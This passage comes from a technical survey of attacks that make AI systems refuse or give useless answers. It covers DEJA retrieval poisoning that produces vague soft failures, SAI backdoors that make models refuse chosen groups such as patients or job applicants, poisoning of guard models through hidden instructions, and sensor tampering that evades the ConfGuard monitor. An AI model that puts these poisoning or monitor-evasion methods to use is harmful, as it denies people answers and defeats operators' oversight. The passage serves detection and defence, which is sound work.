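Processing each document separately may be more promising than judging the documents' style. RobustRAG, which the survey describes, does this and then combines the results. Its guarantee holds only if the good evidence outweighs the bad, which could still be the case with one blocking document among five. Xu and colleagues class it as a defence against wrong answers, and Li and colleagues did not test it against TabooRAG.

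A version that uses less computation would run only after an abstention. The system could rerun the question several times, leaving out a different document each time. If the model answers only when one particular document is missing, the operator can examine that document as a possible cause. With five documents and an abstention rate of 3 percent, this would add an average of 0.15 model calls per question. GPT-5.2 left nearly half the NQ questions unanswered without an attack, and at that rate the reruns would add more than two calls per question.

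## Vague answers that do not count as refusals

A planted document can also make an answer useless without blocking it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a paper from the ACL 2026 conference on computational linguistics, describes an attack called DEJA (Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack). The attack leads a RAG system to write a fluent, on-topic reply that gives no definite answer. The researchers call this a *soft failure*.

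In the DEJA paper's opening example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". Without an attack, the system finds suitable documents and answers. An ordinary blocking document would make it reply "I don't know". Under DEJA, the system acknowledges the question and discusses the song, but cites invented conflicts between sources as a reason not to give a definite answer. This is an abstention because the system has withheld the answer, but nothing in the reply signals a refusal. The user may assume that the collection has no good source.

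In a second example, the question was where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. Before the attack, the system named Bass Lake, California. Afterward, it mentioned Bass Lake alongside two other lakes, said the records conflicted and advised the user to consult several sources. A program that only checked whether the reply contained the correct name would have marked this reply correct.

### Aiming for a middle score

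DEJA uses an LLM to give each reply an Answer Utility Score from 1 to 5. The score depends on whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is new information rather than background or padding.

| Score | Kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Concise, accurate and definite |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question but is slightly wordy |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks precision or an important detail |
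| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure |
| 1.0–1.9 | Explicit refusal or a report of insufficient information |

The Bass Lake reply fell from 5.0 to 2.8.

To write a document, the attacker's LLM first picks one of six excuses for not answering, such as conflicting sources, incomplete records or a dependence on the user's circumstances. The document opens with the target question and a passage of related vocabulary, which help the search find it and prepare the model for the excuse. The program then tries several versions of the rest on the target system and keeps those whose replies score closest to 3.0. For a reply with score *u*, the distance from the target is

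D(u) = 1.5 × |u − 3.0| if u > 3.5, and |u − 3.0| otherwise.

DEJA searches for replies with a score close to 3. A vague reply with a score of 2.8 is therefore closer to the target than a flat refusal, which scores 1.0 and is 2 away, or a perfect answer, which is 3 away. A search for the least useful reply would end in refusals, which an operator can count. DEJA needed three to five rounds on average, with 5 to 10 versions in each, so a few dozen queries were usually enough, compared with about 5,000 for jamming.

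### Results on old and newer models

The researchers drew 100 questions from each of three datasets: NQ, HotpotQA and FiQA, which covers financial advice. They dropped questions on which the system scored below 4.0 before the attack, 5 to 33 of each 100 depending on the setup. They also let the system fetch one extra document so that the planted one could not push out a useful source. The table gives the percentages of soft failures and explicit refusals, in that order, for one of the two search models they tried.

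| Model | NQ | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.3 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 0.0 | 79.9 / 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.2 / 1.9 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 4.5 |

Soft failures stayed above 79 percent and explicit refusals below 15 percent throughout. Most of the effect does not depend on the search. In one test on HotpotQA, documents that the LLM wrote in a single attempt caused soft failures on 73 percent of questions, compared with 81 percent for the full method.

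The paper's comparison with jamming is less reliable. The researchers adapted jamming to produce vague answers. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, the attacked system gave vague answers to 27 percent of questions and refused to answer 38 percent. But these percentages are consistent with a count over all 100 questions, including 22 that the system had failed before any attack, so jamming may not have caused all of the refusals.

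All three models in the table date from 2023, and newer ones were less vulnerable, to varying degrees. Documents written for Llama-2-7B and used unchanged on other systems caused soft failures on 71 percent of NQ questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67 percent with GPT-4.1 mini and 47 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Optimizing the documents against each of these models raised the rates to 94, 76 and 58 percent. Among small open models, Llama-3-8B did little better than its predecessors, while Qwen3-4B gave vague answers to 41 to 77 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models, and nobody has published results for DEJA on the strongest current ones.

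### Filters, rewording and self-checks

A perplexity filter catches most jamming documents but does little against DEJA. The filter had a 0.55 chance on NQ and a 0.76 chance on HotpotQA of rating a planted document as less probable than an ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On FiQA the chance was 0.20 because the planted documents read more smoothly than the genuine financial texts, so the filter would have removed genuine texts first.

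Rewording the user's question lowered the soft-failure rate from 96.7 to 91.3 percent on NQ, from 97.8 to 94.5 percent on FiQA and from 85.1 to 83.9 percent on HotpotQA. Fetching ten documents instead of four did not help, and on Mistral-7B it raised the rate from 86 to 92 percent. The researchers also say that one document often spoils the answers to three to five related questions, but they give no measurements for this.

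Methods that make the model check its own work did better. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model verifies and revises its answer, cut soft failures from 91 to 62 percent on NQ and from 82 to 57 percent on HotpotQA. Self-RAG, which trains a model to criticize what it retrieves and writes, cut them to between 60 and 68 percent but raised explicit refusals to between 9 and 25 percent. Explicit refusals also leave users without an answer, but an operator who counts refusals would have seen the increase.

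### Labelling a response as an abstention

An operator can't fill in an abstention profile until a person or program has decided which responses are abstentions. The DEJA researchers ran standard yes-or-no refusal classifiers on the attacked replies and found a refusal rate of almost zero on every dataset. The Answer Utility Score put up to 14.5 percent of the HotpotQA replies in its lowest band, so the classifiers probably missed some plain statements of ignorance as well as the vague answers.

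Phrase matching, which searches each reply for wording such as "I cannot", is the method that needs the least computing. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, checked it against human labels for 934 responses and found a false-positive rate of 13.1 percent. Adding a length rule, to catch replies that begin like a refusal but go on to answer, lowered the rate to 8.8 percent, with an overall accuracy of 93.8 percent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching correctly labeled 90.0 percent of the responses on which human readers agreed, compared with 96.3 percent for the guard model WildGuard. A phrase list fits some models' wording better than others', so a model update can change the number of refusals counted even if the model declines as often as before.

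Providers attach stop codes to show why a reply ended, and these codes are accurate for the events they record. OpenAI uses "content_filter" when its filters remove content and "stop" when a reply ends naturally. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, programs can also detect the model's own safety refusals if the developer requests replies in a fixed format. But codes cover only a small part of abstention. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21 percent of the time. An error code showed that a filter had blocked the reply in only 2 percent of cases, so nearly all the abstentions arrived as ordinary text.

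Automatic fallback hides some blocks too. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a second model answers a blocked request, the final code is "end_turn", the same as for any finished reply. Operators have to count these blocks from the list of attempts in the response. For about an hour after a block, later turns in the conversation may go straight to the second model, with no new block to count. A soft failure ends like any other answer, so the codes don't record it.

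### Using a model as judge

An LLM that reads each reply can recognize abstentions in any wording. Several studies compared such LLM judges with human readers. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers agents that should hold back from a task, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers unanswerable questions, and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) covers models that learn to judge their own knowledge. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses replies selected because they were hard to classify.

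| Study | Replies compared | Judge agreed with people | Errors that were false abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain* | 200 | 98% | 4 of 4 |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 | 95% | Not given |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | 89 | 91% | 7 of 8 |
| *Over-Searching* | 100 | 84% | 10 of 16 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* | 100 | 84% | 13 of 16 |

In the four studies that report which way the judge erred, 34 of 44 errors were answers wrongly labeled as abstentions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition* traces most of its false positives to hedging, where the response discussed missing information at length but ended with a definite answer. A judge with this bias might flag DEJA's replies, but it would also flag careful answers that nobody had tampered with.

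False positives matter most when abstentions are rare. Let *a* be the true share of abstentions, *s* the share of them that the judge catches and *f* the share of real answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

r = s·a + f·(1 − a).

With *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.03, roughly the rates in *AgentAbstain*, a true share *a* of 2 percent is measured as *r* = 4.9 percent, and most of the flagged replies are ordinary answers. Comparisons over time are less distorted, because *r* changes by (*s* − *f*) times the change in *a*, so an 8-point rise in *a* raises *r* by 7.8 points. For soft failures, a refusal classifier's *s* is close to zero, so *r* barely changes however many there are.

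This reasoning holds only while the judge stays the same. *PowerBench* (2026) ran two judges on 2,880 replies, and they disagreed on 151. In 133 of these, only the judge that the study adopted classified the reply as a refusal. Switching judges would therefore change the refusal rate by 4 percentage points, even with identical replies. A manual review found that the adopted judge had counted as refusals some replies that steered the user towards a different goal, while the other judge had not.

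Written rules for judges also differ. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply made only of caveats as a refusal, while a yes-or-no prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts partial help as compliance. The Bass Lake reply could be counted as either. People also find this boundary hard to judge. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system, entered in a competition to detect evasive answers in interviews with US presidents, mainly confused ambivalent replies with clear ones, as human annotators had done.

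### A flat refusal count

A graded score avoids forcing vague replies into one of two categories. Four graduate students rated 50 DEJA replies from each dataset, and the soft-failure rates from their ratings were within 2.5 points of those from GPT-4.1 mini, the study's judge. But GPT-4.1 mini had also guided the attack's search, which may have favoured replies that it scores as vague. When the researchers scored one NQ experiment with four judges, the rate ranged from 80.8 percent with GPT-4.1 to 90.9 percent with GPT-4.1 mini, so an operator needs to keep the same judge here too.

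The score also doesn't reliably measure truth. The judge is given only the question and the reply, so it may give a high score to a confident false answer and a low score to an honest report that experts disagree. A low score is therefore suspicious only if answers to similar questions used to score higher.

To illustrate what the score adds, suppose an assistant receives 400 questions a week about pensions, and in the second week someone plants documents that make many of its answers vague.

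| Reply | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal or "I don't know" (below 2.0) | 20 | 20 |
| Vague (2.0–3.5) | 40 | 210 |
| Useful (3.6 or more) | 340 | 170 |

The refusal rate is 5 percent in both weeks, while the number of useful answers has halved. Phrase matching and stop codes would miss this change. The average score could also mislead. If refusals score 1.5, vague replies 3.0 and useful ones 4.5, the average falls only from 4.2 to about 3.6, just above the soft-failure band. The share of replies scoring 3.5 or less shows the change much more clearly, rising from 15 to 57.5 percent. The operator could detect a change that large by scoring 100 randomly chosen replies a week.

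## Models trained to refuse a chosen topic

An attacker who can change the model can train it to refuse ordinary questions about a chosen topic, whoever asks them. This attack doesn't require a planted document or an optimized string, so the operator has no malicious text to delete. The cause is in the model's weights.

Outsiders can make a company's model refuse a chosen topic because few companies train a model from scratch. Many download an open model and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits the model to a task. People share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face, so an attacker can train a useful one with the refusal hidden in it and wait for others to install it.

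### Refusals paired with normal answers

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes a version of this attack called Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI). The attacker adds training examples in which the model apologizes and declines to answer harmless questions about a target group, along with examples in which it answers the same questions about a comparable group. For example, the model might refuse a question about men but answer the same question about women. These pairs teach the model to refuse based on the group, not the kind of question.

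Refusals tend to spread beyond the chosen topic when the training data lacks contrasting examples of normal answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that an existing dataset for implanting refusals often made models refuse even when the intended trigger was absent. The paper corrected this by adding normal answers to harmless requests.

Al Mamun and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples, mostly general instructions, with 300 safety examples and up to 1,200 poisoned examples. Their targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Four open models trained with all 1,200 poisoned examples refused 88 to 91 percent of questions about the targets and 2 to 3 percent of questions on other topics. The table shows Llama2-7B's refusal rate, averaged over the four targets, for different amounts of poisoned data.

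| Poisoned examples out of 10,000 | Share of training data | Targeted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |
| 200 | 2% | 68% |
| 500 | 5% | 76% |
| 800 | 8% | 84% |
| 1,200 | 12% | 90% |

These figures give little support to the paper's claim that 0.1 percent of the data is enough to induce bias, because a refusal rate of 4 percent is barely above the rate of about 2 percent on other topics. The evidence that small doses work is stronger for a narrower target. When the researchers targeted only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, 0.2 percent of the data, or about 20 examples, produced refusal rates of 73 percent on Llama2-7B and 76 percent on Llama3.1-8B.

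Standard quality tests would not expose the attack. The poisoned Llama2-7B scored 4.16 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.18 for a clean version, and its safety score also stayed about the same.

### Effects on patients and job applicants

Al Mamun and colleagues then put poisoned adapters into complete applications. The first was ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks for a patient's ethnicity at the start. The researchers poisoned the adapter to refuse South Asian patients and then trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients, as a developer would. With 1 percent poisoned data, the chatbot refused 23 percent of medical questions from patients listed as South Asian and almost none of the same questions from other patients.

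The second application screened CVs with a model that summarized each one and then judged from the summary whether the candidate suited the job. The researchers trained the model to refuse to summarize the CVs of Stanford graduates. A refusal lists no qualifications, so the model then rejected the candidate. At 1 percent poisoning, the system rejected 27 percent of 100 suitable Stanford graduates, compared with 2 percent when the same CVs named other universities.

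The recruiter in this example sees a rejection, not a refusal. An operator who counted abstentions only in the final output would find none, so pipelines with several steps need a count at each step.

### Why refusal is easy to implant

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker only has to make it do so more often. Let *p* be the probability that the model refuses a given question before the attack, and α the probability that the attacker wants. The smallest change to the model's output distribution that achieves this, measured as a KL divergence, is

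D(α ‖ p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

How much an attacker must change the model depends heavily on how likely the desired response already is. Raising the probability of a refusal from 1 percent to 90 percent takes a change of 3.8 units. Raising the probability of a specific false statement from one in a million to 90 percent takes 12.1 units, and more if the attacker also has to change how the model words it.

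The paper overstates the argument. According to its formal statement, training a model to refuse changes it less than training it to give an alternative answer whenever that answer needs any rewording. But if a model already gives an alternative answer half the time, raising that to 90 percent requires a change of only 0.37 units, plus the change needed for the rewording. That total can be far smaller than the change needed to make the model refuse. The argument holds for answers that the model would hardly ever give.

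An experiment supports that narrower claim. The researchers trained Llama2-7B on 100 questions, once with refusals and once with answers it was unlikely to produce. Training on refusals led to lower loss and changed the weights less. However, stock refusals also resemble one another, which would make them easier to learn in any case.

Defences may have missed the attack partly because it changes the model so little. PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects adapter weights, labelled all ten SAI adapters as harmless, although its training data included other SAI adapters. A second detector looks for unusual activations while the model runs. It caught nearly every prompt that triggered older kinds of poisoning, but its reported accuracy on SAI was 5 to 13 percent. The other published scores suggest that these figures are the share of targeted prompts it caught rather than true accuracy. A third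 method discards the training examples that are hardest for the model to learn. Discarding half the data removed 48 percent of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would.

Implanted refusals are also hard to remove. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that they were harder to suppress than other implanted behaviours, probably because they use some of the same internal mechanisms as legitimate safety refusals. Further training weakens them but does not erase them. After 150 training passes through 1,000 examples about cricket, Llama2-7B still refused 19 to 27 percent of questions about the SAI targets.

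SAI also works in federated learning, where several organizations train a model jointly without sharing their data. Each participant trains a copy and sends its weight changes to a server, which averages them. With one malicious participant in ten, the joint model refused about 59 percent of targeted questions, or 66 percent if that participant also altered its training objective. Four defences that discount or discard suspicious weight changes made little difference when two of the ten participants were malicious.

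### Other ways to poison the training

Zhang and colleagues, whose optimized strings made guard models block everything, also poisoned OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. After training on ten safe requests paired with refusals, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4 percent of harmless test requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3 percent. They then used 20 examples to implant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Half of these examples paired requests containing an innocuous phrase with refusals, and the rest paired requests without it with normal answers. When the prompt contained the phrase, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8 percent of requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5 percent.

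The backdoor used twice as many examples, so the trigger alone may not explain why the attack was stronger. The attack also does not select a topic. Like an optimized string, the trigger phrase has to be added to the user's request, for example through a prompt template, but a reader who found it there would have no reason to suspect it.

A topic can serve as the trigger for refusals. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data that a developer might use to score better on FalseReject, a test of whether models answer harmless requests that sound risky. Two percent of the examples showed a model refusing harmless questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. After training, two small models' scores on the unaltered test rose from 53 to 90 and from 50 to 87, but the models refused 92 and nearly 100 percent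 of new harmless questions on the two chosen topics.

The developer would therefore see false refusals fall overall while the model refused to answer people seeking help with self-harm or drugs. A filter for improbable text caught none of the poisoned examples, which read more smoothly than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter for unusually smooth text might do better. When they used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, the attack worked at most 30 percent of the time. They ran each experiment only once, so the exact rates could vary.

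Guard models are vulnerable too, especially if their developers update them quickly. When a new jailbreak appears, some developers have an LLM write variants of it and train the guard model to block them. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the jailbreaks they submitted, which led the LLM to write harmless questions about a chosen subject instead. Those questions entered the training data as examples of unsafe requests. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison about 1 percent of the data.

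The researchers targeted five subjects, one at a time. After this training, Llama Guard 4 blocked an average of 77.8 percent of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7 percent on other subjects. The rate for targeted subjects ranged from 47 percent for high-school biology to 98 percent for professional law. Some attacks also affected subjects they did not target. The attack on econometrics, for example, affected related subjects such as machine learning.

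Huang and colleagues could also target a name. One poisoned model blocked 98 percent of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT and 19 percent of those that mentioned Claude. The figure for Claude was 48 percent when the poisoned questions came from a different source than the safe training examples. When both came from the same source, the name was the main difference between them, much as in SAI's paired questions.

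The developer can protect this process at the step where the LLM writes variants. When the researchers used a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the block rate for professional law fell from 98 percent to zero. They tested only fixed, handwritten instructions, and an attacker who adapted the instructions to the defence might do better.

### An operator that trains in false uncertainty

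The dishonest lender that Rabanser and colleagues imagine does not need to poison anyone else's data, because it owns the model. Their method for making the model unsure about chosen applicants is called Mirage. For the chosen group, it pulls the probability of the correct label towards

t = ε + (1 − ε)/C

and the probability of every other label towards (1 − ε)/C. Here C is the number of labels, and ε is a margin that keeps the correct label ahead. With two labels and ε = 0.2, the correct label gets 0.6, as in the loan experiment. With 20 labels and ε = 0.15, it gets only 0.19. In an image test with those settings, the researchers targeted pictures of willows. The model still classified about 92 percent of them correctly, but its low confidence would have let the operator decline to answer.

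The researchers also prove that an owner can add neurons that lower a network's confidence inside a chosen region and change nothing outside it. An auditor therefore cannot rely on proof that the lender ran its model correctly, because the model itself can contain the manipulation.

Their remedy, Confidential Guardian, checks calibration. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known outcomes. The lender's model makes a prediction for each record, and the procedure sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin *b* it computes

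gap(b) = | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |.

The model fails if the gap in any bin exceeds the tolerance the auditor set. Checking every bin matters because the target group may be too small to affect the average much. In the loan data, the target group made up 2.2 percent of the records, and Mirage raised the average gap across all predictions only from 0.009 to 0.029. The gap in the targeted bin was 0.114.

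A dishonest lender could still report false confidence scores, and even an honest one may not want to hand over its model. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The lender first commits to one model, so it can't substitute another during the audit. The lender then proves that each prediction came from that model and went into the right bin, and that every gap is within the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

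The time and communication required depend on the size of the model. The loan model needed 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per record, so an audit with 10,000 records would take about 70 minutes. For an image model that predicts people's ages, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per picture. At that rate, 1,000 pictures would take almost four days.

The manipulation became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the affected group from the reference data. An auditor who does not know whom the lender wants to turn away therefore needs broad reference data. Models that nobody has manipulated can also be badly calibrated, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. The method suits classifiers with a fixed set of labels and would not directly apply to SAI, where a chatbot may refuse with complete confidence.

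### How refusal spreads to related topics

The refusals caused by an attack on one topic rarely match that topic's boundaries exactly. Vasisht and colleagues measured this with SELECT, a benchmark of 394 harmless concepts arranged in a tree. "Rivers", for example, sits below "water bodies", beside "oceans" and above individual rivers such as the Nile. They made models abstain on one concept at a time, then asked questions about that concept and related ones. They wanted the abstention to extend to narrower concepts but not to broader or neighbouring ones.

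The table shows abstention rates calculated from the published results for four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs.

| Method | Chosen concept | Narrower concepts | Broader and neighbouring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 78% | 54% | 21% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 14% |
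| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63% | 46% | 15% |

Fine-tuning, the method closest to SAI, spread abstention the most to concepts narrower than the chosen one, but it also made the model abstain on nearly a third of questions about broader and neighbouring concepts. The researchers' phrase matching had a false-positive rate of 8.8 percent, so the true figure would be about 24 percent.

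SAI's rate of about 2 percent on other topics seems to conflict with this result. Vasisht and colleagues also trained on normal answers to questions outside the chosen concept, but they did not pair each refused question with an otherwise identical one. Pairing may prevent refusals for the comparison group without preventing them on topics that the attacker left out. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about lawyers might answer questions about doctors but still refuse some about courts.

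In SELECT, refusals spread more to related topics when the target was narrow, and they spread most when the target combined concepts, such as books about people. Models fine-tuned to refuse one combination answered only 48 percent of questions about broader and neighbouring combinations. The SAI attack on one party's healthcare policy also targets a combination, so it might cause refusals about the party's other policies too.

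An operator will probably see abstention rise most on the target topic and less on related ones. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 health questions a week, including 100 about vaccines and 200 about closely related subjects, and normally abstains on 3 percent of each group. If fine-tuning raised abstention to 87 percent for vaccines and 31 percent for the related subjects, the overall rate for health would rise to 17 percent. If the attacker kept the related subjects at 3 percent, it would rise to 11.4 percent. The operator could distinguish these cases with separate rows for vaccines and the related subjects, but not with a single row for health.

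An operator can also make a model refuse questions on a chosen topic without retraining it. *Refusal Steering* (2025) used activation steering to make an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse up to 72 percent of questions about world politics. Refusals of general questions rose modestly.

Some deployed models already refuse more often when a request concerns a particular country, a pattern that a list of subjects would miss. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. The study shows that the country affects refusals, but not whether regulation,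 training data or safety training is responsible, and it is not evidence of an outside attack.

An abstention profile might put all these requests in a single row called "politics". To see the difference, an operator would have to sort questions by the country, company or group they mention, as well as by subject. The operator would also have to count deflections, not only explicit refusals, because the Chinese-developed models shifted from refusal towards deflection when the requests were in Chinese.

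## Sensor readings and signs that make a system stop

Some systems abstain when a number crosses a threshold, and some machines stop when they detect danger. The dishonest lender had to alter its own model to make it uncertain, but an outsider can sometimes make a system abstain or stop by altering what its sensors, cameras or microphones pick up.

### Attacks on confidence scores

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that tiny changes to a photograph can alter a classifier's confidence without altering the label it predicts. Their attack works out which way to nudge each pixel to raise the model's confidence κ. For an image *x* and a step size ε, the altered image is

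x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the prediction is correct, and x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if it is wrong.

If the step changes the label, the program halves ε and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, while the model becomes less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. In a test on a large collection of labelled photographs, the EfficientNet model remained 77.67 percent accurate. But under the strongest attack, almost all of its most confident 20 percent of predictions were wrong.

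Only the part of this attack that lowers confidence in correct answers causes abstention. Galil and El-Yaniv mainly measured errors when the model answered a fixed share of images, so their results do not show how many extra abstentions an operator with a fixed confidence threshold would see. An attacker who wants only abstentions can lower every confidence score, which, unlike the full attack, does not require knowing which predictions are correct.

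Later work suggests that the difficulty depends on the model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studied networks that classify items by their links to other items. It found that lowering their confidence was much harder than raising it, and that many attempts changed nothing. For image classifiers, *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that training on correctly classified, low-confidence examples is an effective defence.

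An attacker may also be able to choose who receives a case that the system hands over. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the component that assigns each case to a model or an expert. An expert who earns a fee per case could profit from such an attack. In an image test with simulated experts, sending cases to the weakest one cut accuracy from 72.8 to 13.4 percent. A hardened version kept 64.8 percent accuracy under the same attack, but without an attack its accuracy was 67.0 percent, below the original system's 72.8 percent.

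### What ConfGuard's calibration guarantees

The AI agent in *ConfGuard* decides when to service industrial machines. A neural network reads a window of recent sensor data and predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left. Someone who tampers with the sensors could make a healthy machine seem close to failure, or a failing one seem healthy. A monitor therefore checks each prediction against the physical limit that remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

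The monitor takes the last 30 predictions it accepted for the machine, adjusts each for the cycles that have passed since, and uses the median as the expected value. If the expected value is 70 cycles left and the network predicts 30, the prediction is 40 cycles too low. When the difference exceeds a threshold, about 20 cycles in the main tests, the monitor rejects the prediction and passes the decision to a maintenance planner.

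The operator chooses a target, ρ, for false alarms. The guarantee is that, for a new machine,

expected share of clean windows escalated ≤ ρ.

"Clean" means that nobody has tampered with the data, though the machine itself may be worn out. To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on the complete histories of *m* other machines. If Lᵢ is the share of machine *i*'s windows that the monitor escalates, the threshold must be high enough that

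(L₁ + … + Lₘ + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ.

The extra 1 accounts for the new machine in the worst case, where the monitor escalates everything. With ρ = 0.05, the operator needs at least 19 histories, because the extra 1 would contribute 1/20 even if none of them produced a false alarm.

Complete histories matter because false alarms can come in runs. The monitor leaves rejected predictions out of its record, so it may compare the next window with outdated values and reject that window too. When the researchers calibrated on individual windows and used only the last five predictions, the monitor escalated 14 percent of clean windows instead of the intended 5 percent.

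With the proper calibration, the monitor escalated 2.7 percent of 10,196 clean windows from 100 simulated aircraft engines, well below the target of 5 percent. But the guarantee covers only the average across machines. For one engine in ten, the monitor escalated at least 7.6 percent of windows. The rate also depends on wear, and was 8 percent in a test that used only engines already deteriorating. An ageing fleet could therefore produce more abstentions without any attack.

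### Forcing the monitor to abstain

The researchers then made small changes to the sensor data, designed to break the physical limit, and the monitor abstained on 96.1% of queries. The guaranteed bound does not apply to tampered data, because it assumes that the new machine's data resemble the calibration data as if both came from the same population.

More calibration would not solve the problem, because including attacked histories would raise the threshold and let attackers make larger false changes without detection. The monitor is still worth having because it prevents many wrong decisions. A single covert change could trigger needless maintenance on 4.6 percent of healthy windows, compared with 52.9 percent if the monitor checked only that predictions stayed within a fixed range. An attacker who shifted the readings gradually could still trigger needless maintenance on 63.8 percent.

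The researchers answer that forced abstention is conspicuous and that the agent does nothing wrong. The first point is fair when the monitor rejects nearly everything, but the second holds only while people can keep up with the escalated cases. The paper assumes that each review takes half an hour and costs $45, so the attack costs about $43 per decision. An operator with 1,000 decisions a day would need about 480 hours of review a day, compared with 14 normally. A machine that was really failing would wait in the same queue as the false alarms. The $43 covers only labour and excludes the $50,000 that the paper assigns to each missed failure.

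A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused such a queue without an attack. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

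### Attacks that stay within the normal rate

An attacker does not have to force abstention all the time. Suppose an operator runs 100 machines with a normal escalation rate of 2.7 percent, and the attack works as often as it did in the paper's test.

| Attack | Escalation rate across the fleet |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| All windows from one machine | 3.6% |
| 2 percent of windows from every machine | 4.6% |
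| All windows from every machine | 96.1% |

An operator who waits for the rate to exceed the 5 percent target would notice only the last attack. Tracking each machine's rate separately would reveal the attack in the second row at once. Detecting the attack in the third row requires comparing the rate with the fleet's usual 2.7 percent, because 5 percent is the upper limit for false alarms rather than the expected rate.

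An occasional attack on one machine is harder to find. A machine with 100 windows would normally have two or three escalations, but about one machine in ten has roughly eight or more, so an attacker could add five without making the machine look unusual. Those five might be enough to delay a repair if they came when no planner was on duty. The claim that forced abstention is easy to notice therefore applies to attacks on the whole fleet, but not to occasional attacks on one machine.

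Control engineers have studied a similar problem. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "hidden attacks", which produce alarms exactly as often as false alarms normally occur. These attacks are meant to disturb the machine rather than cause alarms, but an attacker who controls the sensors could also suppress some ordinary false alarms and trigger others at more damaging moments, leaving the total unchanged. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) therefore checks the data for non-random patterns instead of counting alarms.

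*ConfGuard* proposes a statistical test for unusual escalation rates and a limit on escalations per machine, and evaluates neither. A limit would protect the planners from overload, but once a machine reached it, the operator would have to either act on predictions that the monitor had rejected or leave the machine without decisions. An attacker could force this choice by triggering enough escalations early to reach the limit.

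### Robots that hear false alarms

Machines that move through public or shared spaces usually stop when it is unclear whether continuing is safe, so an attacker can stop them by creating that uncertainty. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) calls this weakness a "semantic denial of service". Its testing program searched for harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, that would make driving software unnecessarily stop or give up a manoeuvre. It found nine such flaws in three open-source planning programs.

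Steinberg and Gal studied the same weakness in robots controlled by vision-language models, which take in images and text. In their April 2026 simulation of a home robot, a model received a task, a picture of a room and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose one of 25 actions. The researchers inserted hazard warnings or short stop orders into the transcript. They did not play sounds, so the results assume that speech recognition would transcribe the words correctly.

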